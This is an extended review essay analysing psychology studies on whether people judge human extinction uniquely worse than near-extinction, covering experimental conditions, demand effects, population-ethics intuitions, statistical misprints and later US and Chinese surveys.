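The good-future condition, the article's "utopia condition", changed the description of every outcome. If there is no catastrophe, humanity lives on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime, depression or sadness. If 80% of people die, humanity eventually returns to its original size and then enjoys the same future. If everyone dies, no humans ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture is lost forever.

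Schubert and colleagues used the good-future description to test whether people's judgments depend on how good they expect the future to be. They predicted that it, too, would make more people judge extinction uniquely bad. The share who did rose to 77% in Britain and 67% in the United States, significantly higher than in both the control and reminder conditions. Among the Oxford students, who were tested only with the control and good-future versions, the shares were 37% and 77% (63 of 82) respectively.

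Among people committed to reducing existential risk, the figure rose from 86% in the control condition to 95% (35 of 37), a difference that chance could easily explain. It had little room to rise, and many of these people were probably already picturing a long and good future.

According to the article, the good-future text draws attention to the long term, as the reminder does, and adds that the long term will be extraordinarily good. On this reading, the extra 26 or 27 percentage points over the reminder come from the quality of the future. But the text also makes both recovery and a long future certain rather than possible. The loss of knowledge and culture appears only in this version, and it could sway someone who cares more about science and art than about the happiness of future people. No version changed just one of these features, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

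Schubert was more open about this in the talk than in the article. The talk lists doubts about recovery and about the quality of the future as reasons why people might care little about losing that future, and Schubert described the good-future text as "a very strong manipulation". Asked about next steps, Schubert added that somewhat fewer people might judge extinction uniquely bad if the description were weaker.

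One advantage of changing everything together is that it helps separate people's moral views from their forecasts. The same long and good future follows whether or not the 80% catastrophe happens, so only extinction prevents it. Anyone who accepts these premises and gives future lives more than a tiny weight should choose the second difference, between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

Still, 23% of the British participants, 33% of the Americans and 23% of the students chose the first difference. They are the most likely to believe that those who never exist lose nothing, or that a duty to people already alive comes before any number of future lives. But some of them probably didn't believe the promise, answered carelessly or subtracted the percentages, so the share who hold such a view may well be smaller.

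The majority's answer depends on the instruction to suppose an excellent future, which few people seem to expect. Participants in Study 1 expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and Schubert mentioned another preliminary study in which people expected it to be slightly worse. The 77% therefore doesn't show what people judge when they rely on their own expectations.

Schubert found the apparent role of pessimism encouraging, because a factual belief should be easier to change with information than a deeply held moral conviction. People who underestimate past progress might indeed become more hopeful if they learned about it. But nobody knows that the future will be free of war and sadness. An honest campaign could argue only that the future might be very good, which is closer to the cautiously worded reminder than to the promise that produced the large majorities.

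### Whether the prompts lead people to an answer

The good-future text describes survival in superlatives and emphasises what extinction would destroy, and participants are asked which difference is greater immediately afterwards. This looks a lot like a leading question. Participants read nothing comparable in favour of the other answer, and some may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

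Psychologists call this last possibility an experimenter demand effect, and several teams have tried to measure it. For *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2026), Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues recruited 2,252 Americans on Prolific, which also supplied the 2019 study's British participants. In one experiment, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases to help develop cures, and decided whether to quit. The researchers told one group that they expected people to be more likely to quit after reading the instructions, and told another group the opposite.

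Participants understood the message. When asked to guess the hypothesis, 85% of the first group thought the researchers expected people to quit, compared with 32% of the other. But similar shares quit, 58% in one group and 53% in the other, and chance could explain the gap. Pooling this experiment with two others, Woodley and colleagues concluded that demand effects in studies like these are unlikely to exceed a fifth of a standard deviation.

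An effect of that size would have raised the British control figure from 23% to about 31%. The reminder raised it to 50% and the good future to 77%, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain most of either increase.

Other research also suggests that people's wish to give researchers the expected answer has little effect on survey experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the purpose. This didn't change the results, and even paying respondents to give the expected answer made no detectable difference on average. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the recent evidence and concluded that the potential impact of these effects is limited.

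These studies don't fully answer the objection, because revealing a hypothesis differs from giving people one-sided information. A participant who reads only about the benefits of survival may sincerely change their mind. The reminder also directly asked participants to consider the long term, and a direct request can influence people more than a hint. Woodley and colleagues cite an earlier study of economic games in which telling participants they would be doing the researchers a favour shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Another team tried the same kind of request in different tasks and found only small and inconsistent effects. A request to consider the long term is milder than a request for a favour, but participants may still infer that the researchers think the long term is important.

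In the 2019 experiments, the zebra and sterilization versions also raised the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, although the American sterilization result was uncertain. Neither version contained praise of survival or any mention of the future, so people's answers can shift without a prompt that favours one side.

The one-sidedness also matters less for the good-future version than it seems, because researchers have to describe an excellent future to find out whether people would care about losing it. The result is good evidence that most participants aren't indifferent to such a future, but it doesn't show what they would think unprompted.

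The objection is stronger against the reminder, which Schubert and colleagues treat as correcting a simple oversight. A balanced reminder would have asked people to consider both the deaths and the long-term consequences. After the talk, an audience member asked whether the team had considered stressing suffering instead, to push people towards the first difference. Schubert said it had not. If that version cut the share well below 23%, the natural conclusion would be that people follow whichever consideration they have just read about. Without that test, we can't tell whether the reminder worked by pointing out something people had overlooked or simply by emphasising it.

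In the blog post about the study, Schubert concluded more cautiously that people's views about how bad extinction is "may be relatively unstable", which fits either explanation. Small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but Schubert thought the effects might be especially large for questions about extinction.

### The link with reflective thinking

Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. To get it right, people usually have to question the first answer that comes to mind.

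In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people a set of such problems online. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a drill and a hammer, 67% gave the tempting answer and only 26% got it right.

In both the British and the American study, people with higher scores were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. Each additional point was associated with about 16% higher odds of that judgment in Britain and about 23% higher odds in the United States. For someone with a 50% chance of giving that judgment, one more point would mean a chance of about 54% in Britain or 55% in the United States. This link is modest and much smaller than the effect of the good-future text.

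Schubert and colleagues think the finding could mean that deliberate thought leads people to judge extinction uniquely bad, while intuition leads them to the opposite answer. But they didn't make anyone think harder, so the link may come from something else that distinguishes high scorers, such as education or having already met the arguments about extinction. High scorers may also have read the text added in the reminder and good-future conditions more carefully. Because the result is reported for all the versions combined, this could explain part of the link.

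Psychologists also disagree about what the test measures. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, found that it measured calculation more than reflection. In one of their studies, reflection explained nothing about people's decisions beyond what numerical ability explained. Meyer and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of this dispute, later found a correlation of 0.75 between the test and an ordinary mathematics test. But the reflection test better predicted people's beliefs and preferences, so it seems to measure both calculation and reflection.

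Being good with numbers is no obvious reason to judge extinction uniquely bad, and anyone who treated the question as subtraction would choose the first difference. This slightly favours the reflection explanation. An experiment that gave some participants more time, or asked them to justify each answer before choosing, would be much stronger evidence than a correlation with test scores.

### Errors in the published statistics

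Three of the four chi-squared values that Schubert and colleagues printed for the British study are wrong, as they don't match the 2019 article's own counts. Each test compared an altered version with the control, and a larger value means that chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference. The table compares the printed values with values recalculated from the counts using Yates's correction, which also reproduces the article's other results.

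| British version compared with control | Printed chi-squared | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 8.82 | 20.1 |
| Sterilization | 23.83 | 23.8 |
| Reminder | 29.90 | 30.3 |
| Good future | 30.30 | 119.3 |

These look like copying mistakes. The 8.82 is the correct value for the American zebra comparison. The 29.90 belongs to the British comparison between the good-future and reminder conditions, where it also appears. The 30.30 is the value for the reminder, printed one comparison too late.

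The article mislabels its Cognitive Reflection Test results. It gives 0.15 for the British sample under "Exp(B)", which normally means an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.15 would mean that the odds of judging extinction uniquely bad fell by 85% with each point on the test, the reverse of what the article reports. The figure must be the underlying coefficient, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.16. The article prints 1.6, probably because someone dropped a digit. The American figure has the same wrong label, but its coefficient of 0.21 matches the printed odds ratio of 1.2.

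The misprints don't change the conclusions, because the percentages come directly from the counts and all the corrected British comparisons remain highly significant. For the zebra and good-future versions, the misprints made the evidence look weaker than it was.

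## How people value future lives and humanity's duration

The 2019 experiments did not show whether people who chose the first difference care little about future people or expect the future to go badly. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked about people's values more directly. They described imaginary populations, stated how happy everyone in them was, and asked people to judge which were better or worth having. Because the researchers supplied these facts, people's expectations about the real future should have affected their answers less.

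The team ran nine experiments, all with Americans recruited online. The abstract reports 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776, so the abstract's figure is probably a misprint. After exclusions, 4,191 people remained. None of the experiments compared extinction with near-extinction, so any conclusion about that comparison is an inference from the results.

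The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later asked two experts to assess the paper. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, rated it highly but noted that some results seem to contradict each other. The other expert, an anonymous experimental economist, liked the design but thought the utilitarian framework overlooks much of what makes human lives go well (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, 2025).

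### How many happy people outweigh the unhappy ones

In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of them always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Another group was asked what percentage of each person's life would have to be happy, and the average answer was 75%.

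Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues later told 278 people that the experiences were mild and exactly matched, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. The required share of happiness fell to 62% for populations and 60% for individual lives, or about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Many people therefore weigh happiness and suffering equally, and the rest raise the average.

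These ratios matter for extinction because they determine how good the future must be for its loss to be bad overall. For example, if a happy life is worth 1, an unhappy life is worth −*s*, and a share *h* of future people are happy, the average life is worth *h* − *s*(1 − *h*).

| Share of future people who are happy | Suffering counts equally (*s* = 1) | Suffering counts 1.5 times | Suffering counts 3 times |
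|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would find a future in which everyone is happy about 1.7 times as valuable as one in which 80% are. For someone who gives suffering three times as much weight as happiness, the first future would be five times as valuable as the second, and a future with 70% happy people would be worse than no future at all. So the more weight people give to suffering, the more their judgment of extinction should depend on how good they expect the future to be. The good-future condition promised a world that belongs in the bottom row, where the weight on suffering makes no difference. That may be one reason Schubert and colleagues found clear majorities only with this promise.

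Bruers offers another explanation for the ratios, which David Reinstein of The Unjournal includes in a summary of the evaluations. The team asked participants only what would make a world "overall positive". People may want a clear majority of happy people before they call a world positive, and perhaps an equally clear majority of unhappy people before they call it negative. In that case, they give suffering no extra weight. Asking half the participants about an "overall negative" world instead would settle this.

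The exact numbers also aren't very reliable. In another version, 356 people used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with 1 point standing for very mild feelings. If the scale is taken literally, one person at −100 cancels out 100 people at +1, so about 99% of a world's people would have to be mildly happy to offset the extremely unhappy ones. Participants said 82% was enough. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, about 1% would have been enough, but participants said 62%. They adjusted their answers in the right direction, but by far less than the scale implies. The second evaluator objected that the scale relies on a kind of "hedonic arithmetic" foreign to real experience, and these answers suggest that participants weren't doing that arithmetic.

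### Whether creating a happy person makes the world better

In the next experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how adding one person would change that world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint. Even adding a neutral person scored slightly above the midpoint, at 4.23.

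Caviola and colleagues repeated the test with 369 other people, who imagined either an empty world or one with 10 billion neutral people. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the populated one. Fewer than 2% of participants chose the options saying that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

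On average, participants shared neither Narveson's neutrality about making happy people nor the asymmetry, the view that creating an unhappy person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. If people think this way about extinction, they give a future life a weight *w* above zero. The belief that people who never exist lose nothing would then poorly explain why most people in the 2019 control condition chose the first difference.

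But the average can be above the midpoint even if most people chose the midpoint. Ninety people rated adding a happy person to the full world, and their ratings had a mean of 4.74 and a standard deviation of 1.08. The ratings would have the same mean and standard deviation if 54 people had chosen the midpoint, 17 had chosen 5, seven had chosen 6 and 12 had chosen 7, so a majority could have been neutral. The second evaluator points out more generally that an average of different moral positions may not be anyone's view.

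Caviola and colleagues describe two earlier studies by the economist Dean Spears. In one, participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought it morally relevant both that the child's life might be full of happiness and that it might be full of suffering, while 15% thought that only the suffering mattered. In the other, 46% ranked a larger population with excellent lives above a population of 10 billion with equally excellent lives, and 35% did so when the lives were merely good. Few participants therefore rejected the value of a happy child, but fewer than half thought that adding more happy people improves a world of billions. Some participants said they were worried about overpopulation.

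On the total view, a happy life adds the same value wherever it begins, but participants rated it as adding more to an empty world. If they value the first people in a world more than later additions, they should mind losing the last survivors more than losing the same number from a crowded planet, which would support the judgment that extinction is uniquely bad. Concern for average happiness could produce the same ratings, though, because one person determines the average in an otherwise empty world but barely changes it in a world of 10 billion.

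Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality, because their answers may depend on the available options. People may call it good to add one happy person when the only alternative is leaving the world as it is, but change their minds after learning about Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that if each extra life worth living makes the world better, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in bliss. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people might also think it good to create a happy person without thinking anyone has a duty to do so. Someone with that view could regret the loss of future generations and still put present lives first.

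### Larger populations or happier ones

To test whether people value total happiness, the team asked 789 participants to choose between civilizations that would last millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overcrowding. One civilization always had ten times as many people as the other. Some participants read that everyone was happy and others that everyone was unhappy, and all later repeated the task with neutral lives. In the table, ratings above 4 favour the larger civilization and ratings below 4 the smaller one.

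| People alive at any one time | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred a billion to 10 billion. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, they gave a median of 1.5 million. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes a billion people alive at a time, would probably matter less to them than to a total utilitarian. But the two civilizations in each comparison lasted equally long, so the ratings show how people value a larger population, not more generations.

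A preference for smaller populations could make extinction seem uniquely bad. If 80% of humanity died, 1.6 billion people would remain. Someone who considers that a good size for humanity would mourn the dead but see no further loss if the population never grew back. Extinction would also end humanity's future. However, participants didn't have to assume that their civilization was all of humanity, so they may not prefer a smaller human race.

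In other experiments, average happiness mattered more than total happiness. Participants preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 people at +40, although total happiness was 240,000 in both populations. Fewer than half recognised that the totals were equal, but the preference was the same among those who passed every check. Another 213 people compared 1,000 people at +100 with larger but less happy populations. They preferred 100,000 people at +90, were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at +70, and preferred the smaller population when the larger one was at +50. They leaned towards the 1,000 people even over a billion people at +50, whose total happiness was 500,000 times as great.

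In one version of the last experiment, 245 people compared a world of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a world containing the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, they preferred the larger world, which has higher average welfare but far more total suffering. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who were less miserable than the existing average, participants called it bad. Few people seem to hold "the higher the average, the better" as a considered principle, even though many of their choices follow it.

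Someone who did hold it would judge extinction mainly by the quality of the future. Suppose *P* people have lived so far at an average welfare of *a*, and *F* more would live at an average of *b* if humanity survived. Survival would then change the average over all of history by:

*F*(*b* − *a*) / (*P* + *F*)

If future lives are like past ones, the gain is zero, however many there are. If they are better, the gain can't exceed *b* − *a*. Participants in the first 2019 study expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so those who cared about the average would see a gain from survival only if present lives are better than past ones. The good-future description makes *b* much larger than *a*, so it should persuade both people who care about averages and people who give suffering extra weight.

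Prompting people to reflect brought them closer to the total view. In the last two experiments, the researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". For the choice between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion at +50, the average rating rose from 2.91 in the intuition group to 3.55 in the reflection group, where 7 meant definitely choosing the billion. Reflection weakened the preference for the thousand but didn't reverse it. In both experiments, the overall effect was statistically significant but small, and the instruction accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers.

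If reflection works the same way for extinction, people who think longer should give more weight to the number of future lives. Caviola and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so their study is better evidence than the 2019 correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test. But they had no group without instructions, so the difference between the groups may be due as much to rushing as to reflection. They also warned the reflection group against following a gut reaction "blindly", which may have suggested that their first answer was wrong.

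### Preventing very bad futures

*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that governments that truly represented the public would give priority to preventing the worst futures. The argument rests on the ratings of large civilizations. As populations grew, the preference for more happy people faded and then reversed, while the preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened. The author infers that people consider it more valuable to prevent a vast miserable population than to secure a vast happy one, and expects the gap to persist or grow if humanity settles space. The author doesn't claim that these public views would make the priority right.

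Much of this holds for choices about population size. Participants leaned only slightly against 10 billion happy people but strongly against 10 billion unhappy ones, and a clear asymmetry remained after Caviola and colleagues adjusted for people's general preferences about population size. The prediction about space has weaker support. Ratings fell by 0.72 points between the smallest and largest civilizations for unhappy lives, but by 1.17 points for neutral ones. A general dislike of large populations could explain why the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger. However, ratings for unhappy lives started nearer the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall, so the data are inconclusive.

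The argument provides even less support for conclusions about extinction, because participants chose between a billion happy people and 10 billion and were never asked to choose between a billion and none. Someone can think a billion people are enough and still consider losing them all a disaster. The experiment with the empty world comes closer to that choice. In that experiment, participants thought that adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad.

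The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites a pilot study of 172 people by the same team. Participants would push a button to create a new world only if it had roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Applied to humanity's future, that standard would make survival undesirable if more than about 1% of future people were unhappy. Presumably few people expect unhappiness to be that rare, yet about two thirds of the people Coleman and colleagues later surveyed called extinction bad. They may have been thinking of the deaths, or they may set a higher standard for creating a new world than for keeping an existing one. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness when asked whether they would create a population than when asked only to evaluate it.

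The extra weight on suffering matters if a very bad future is likely enough. Suppose humanity's future will be either entirely happy or entirely miserable, with the same number of people. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness should see the future as worth having only if the chance of misery is below 25%. At 1.5 times the weight, the limit is 40%. Whether popular values favour preventing miserable futures over preventing extinction therefore depends on how likely people think each outcome is and how much anyone can do about it, which the experiments did not cover.

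### A long history or a large population

Humanity's duration might matter to people apart from the number and happiness of its members. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, tested this by asking people to compare a long, narrow history with a short, wide one:

1 million people at a time × 300,000 years = 300 billion person-years

1 billion people at a time × 300 years = 300 billion person-years

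If everyone lives for a hundred years, each history contains 3 billion lives. The researchers also held happiness constant, so the two histories are equally good on both the total and the average view. Participants preferred the longer history. The team concluded that people value humanity's continued existence beyond the welfare of its members, and planned a follow-up on whether humanity's continuation gives people a sense of personal meaning.

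This evidence is preliminary. The team's short abstract gives the direction of the preference but not its strength or the number of participants, and no full paper appears to have followed. Some people may also have chosen the longer history for its smaller population, since a million people is close to the 1.5 million that participants in the earlier experiment considered ideal. Researchers could test this by comparing 1,000 people for 300,000 years with a million people for 300 years. Both histories contain 300 million person-years, but most people seem to want a civilization larger than 1,000. If participants still chose the longer history, a dislike of large populations couldn't be the reason.

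Some philosophers share the preference. Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, imagines four civilizations that each last a thousand years, either at the same time in different galaxies or one after another. Temkin would find it much worse if the universe became lifeless after the fourth period than if there were only empty space beyond the fourth galaxy, even with equal numbers of equally flourishing beings. Temkin admits that this view may be indefensible but doubts that it is unusual, and the poll of long and short histories gives that guess some support. Temkin cares about flourishing life at many different times, whether or not it is human. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that we should sustain humanity in particular because it has value in itself.

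Mogensen, one of the philosophers behind the 2022 experiments, separates this wish to conserve humanity from the wish to add more flourishing lives. The distinction changes the arithmetic of Parfit's question. Let *C* be the value of humanity's simply continuing, measured in present deaths, and *r* the chance that the survivors of near-extinction die out. Adding these to the earlier formula, extinction is uniquely bad when:

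**(1 − 2*q*)*wF* + (1 − 2*r*)*C* > (2*f* − 1)*N***

A person who gives no weight to future lives (*w* = 0) can now judge extinction uniquely bad. If 80% of people die and the survivors are certain to continue, *C* has to exceed 4.8 billion deaths for this judgment. Doubts about rebuilding also matter less, because humanity continues even if the survivors farm at subsistence level for thousands of years. If the same person sees a 60% chance that civilization never recovers but only a 10% chance that humanity dies out, *C* has to exceed 6 billion deaths. If most people in the 2019 control condition expected the survivors to endure, few of them can have valued humanity's continuation that highly when they answered.

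## Later evidence from the United States and China

Coleman and colleagues asked people directly about human extinction, whereas the experiments with imaginary civilizations had only measured values that bear on it. Their five studies included 2,147 people. Three were surveys, two of Americans and one of people in China, and two were experiments that tried to make Americans give more priority to preventing extinction. The team collected the data between July 2022 and March 2024, circulated the results in 2024 as a working paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, and published them in a journal in February 2026. Both versions describe the same five studies, so the working paper isn't separate confirmation.

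### How many people call extinction bad

The three surveys asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The share of Chinese participants who chose "bad" is within 1.3 percentage points of the share in the first American sample, but the samples are too small to establish that people in the two countries agree. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 points lower in China to 11 points higher.

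These shares look lower than the 78% of Americans who called extinction bad in the first 2019 study. Combining the two American surveys gives 67%, and chance would rarely produce an 11-point gap between samples of this size. But the 2019 participants had no middle option, so some who were unsure or close to neutral may have picked "bad". The gap would disappear if about two in five of the people who chose "neither" would have picked "bad" when given only two options, so these figures can't show whether opinion changed between the surveys. Coleman and colleagues treat the 78% as agreeing with their results, which is fair if the claim is only that most people call extinction bad.

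Even within one survey, the form of the question mattered. The 251 Americans surveyed in 2024 also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 5.56, and 185 people chose 5 or more, although only 166 had called extinction "bad" in the previous question. So at least 19 people gave one of these high ratings after saying that extinction would be good, or neither good nor bad. Asking "how bad" presupposes some badness, which may have influenced their answers.

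The Americans surveyed in 2022 also rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Of the reasons it might be bad, they most strongly endorsed the loss of humanity's progress, a duty towards future generations, and the pain the victims would suffer.

People endorse reasons like these even though few participants in the 2019 control condition judged extinction uniquely bad. One explanation is that the list named considerations that participants might not have thought of themselves. People can also regret the loss of progress and still give more weight to billions of deaths. And the duty to future generations is ambiguous. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept a duty not to leave a ruined world to the people who will live in it, without accepting a duty to make sure such people exist.

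### People who welcome the end of the world

Only 42 people in the three surveys said extinction would be good, too few to reveal much about who they are or why they think so. A larger study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), included people who welcome the end of the world, which sounds similar to extinction. The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. It asked how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether divine forces will cause it, how much control people feel they have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

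Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end of the world more positively, as a necessary step towards a better state. Nonreligious participants did not see it positively.

This doesn't mean that many believers approve of human extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that some people take the end of the world to mean extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, sometimes followed by a utopia. A believer who expects the righteous to live on in a restored world is imagining something much closer to near-extinction in the good-future condition of the 2019 experiments than to extinction. Coleman and colleagues excluded this reading in their 2024 survey by defining extinction as "such that no human being will ever live anymore". Their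 7% is therefore the better estimate of how many Americans would call extinction good, although it may include people who were thinking of an afterlife.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, reports that 28.9% of participants in a study by Billet and colleagues agreed the world would end in their lifetime. This figure can't be treated as a forecast of extinction. It may also differ from the share of all Americans who agree, because the study recruited for religious diversity.

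People who saw the end as good were more tolerant of global risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they were also more supportive of extreme action against those risks. Petrova writes that the researchers found this puzzling. Felton quotes the paper as naming three extreme actions: devoting 10% of American GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. This list may help explain the result, because someone who hopes for a new world may like the idea of overthrowing the present one, whether or not that would reduce the risk.

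People who expected divine forces to bring about the end were less willing to support extreme action, while those who expected humans to cause it were more willing. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, a university article about the research, reports that people who thought the end was near supported more action, contrary to earlier suggestions that such believers care less about the future. These are all correlations, and they concern a much vaguer event than the extinction in Parfit's question.

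### How likely extinction would have to be

In both American surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years was 5%, the same as the 100-year median in the 2018 survey described in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. The Chinese median was 15%. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, because earlier writers had suggested that people in collectivist societies worry less about technology and are more optimistic about the future.

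About three quarters of the participants in each survey put the chance at 1% or more. These estimates resemble those of specialists. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate for this century was 6%. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance doesn't necessarily expect it. Coleman and colleagues note that only 3.1% of participants in Tonn's earlier research gave a time frame of 100 years or less.

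American opinion may also have changed since these surveys. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost the same, at 45% and 44%.

To find out what these estimates meant for priorities, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. They call this the required likelihood.

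| | United States, 2022 | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Required a higher likelihood than they estimated | 71.4% | 64.3% |

Most people in both samples didn't think extinction was likely enough to be the top priority by their own stated standard. The countries did not differ significantly in their estimates (p = 0.10) or in their required likelihoods (p = 0.41). Based on the test statistics, their answers overlapped so much that a randomly chosen Chinese participant would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen US participant only about 55% of the time, and a higher required likelihood about 53% of the time, with ties counted as half.

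That is a small difference, but the comparison has weaknesses beyond sample size. The team recruited Americans through Prolific and Chinese participants through Lucid, another commercial survey platform. In China, 59 of the 202 recruits failed the attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the United States. If inattentive people also passed the check more often in China, their answers could have hidden a real difference or created a false one. The Chinese participants were also fairly young, averaging 35 years old, and only 38% were women.

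People could require a 30% likelihood of extinction before putting its prevention first and still think extinction would be extremely bad, because priorities also depend on how much anyone can do and what else needs attention. Of the Americans surveyed in 2022, 92.4% said humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk. In a later sample of 568 Americans, only about two thirds leaned towards agreeing that society could reduce it "meaningfully" this century. People who doubt that spending would achieve much have a good reason to require a high likelihood before putting prevention first.

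Other evidence suggests that many people's required likelihoods don't express a settled view. In the 2022 survey, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risks of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", yet 71.4% of participants gave required likelihoods that implied it should not be. The two shares add up to 134%, so at least a third of the sample must have done both. Some may have read "the very highest priority" as "a very high priority" when they only had to agree or disagree. Others may have given a percentage only because the survey asked for one.

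The same participants thought the world should spend far more on reducing extinction risks. Their median estimate of current spending was 2% of global income, and their median recommendation was 11%. They did not have to say what the world should give up to pay for the increase.

When Americans in the 2024 survey had to rank eight issues, extinction prevention came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32. Healthcare averaged 2.63 and car crashes 6.67. But few people may have considered extinction prevention a middling concern. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, the largest of the eight and larger than the 2.29 that would result if equal numbers of people had put it in each position. This means many people placed it at or near the bottom, while a sizeable group placed it at or near the top. Respondents agreed much more about healthcare, whose ranks had a standard deviation of only 1.55.

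### Asking first about a city of one million

If people's priorities follow from their required likelihoods, lowering the required likelihood should raise the priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,000 Americans in January 2023. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be this century before reducing it should be society's very highest priority. Then all participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

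The idea comes from a fundraising technique called unit asking, in which donors say how much they would give to help one person before deciding how much to give to a group. Donations often barely change with the number of people in need, and thinking about one person first is supposed to make the group's size harder to ignore. Here, the city was meant to make the scale of extinction more obvious.

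Afterwards, participants compared extinction prevention with healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize reducing extinction risks). The table shows these results and those of the team's other experiment, which trained people to weigh probabilities against stakes.

| Group | Median required likelihood | Required more than they estimated | Average priority of extinction |
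|---|---|---|---|
| World question only | 20% | 75.1% | 0.54 |
| City question first | 9.5% | 62.7% | 0.64 |
| No training | 22% | 60.9% | −0.68 |
| Training | 20% | 77.0% | −0.69 |

The city question cut the median required likelihood from 20% to 9.5%, but the average priority rose by only 0.10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't set their priorities mainly by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be.

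The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate fell by about 12 percentage points, so for roughly seven in eight participants the city question made no difference to whether extinction met their standard. If the remaining eighth had each raised their priority rating by one point, the overall average would have risen by about 0.12. That is almost exactly the rise the researchers observed, and an experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish it from zero. The result rules out a large general shift in priorities, but people who changed their minds about the standard may also have changed their priorities.

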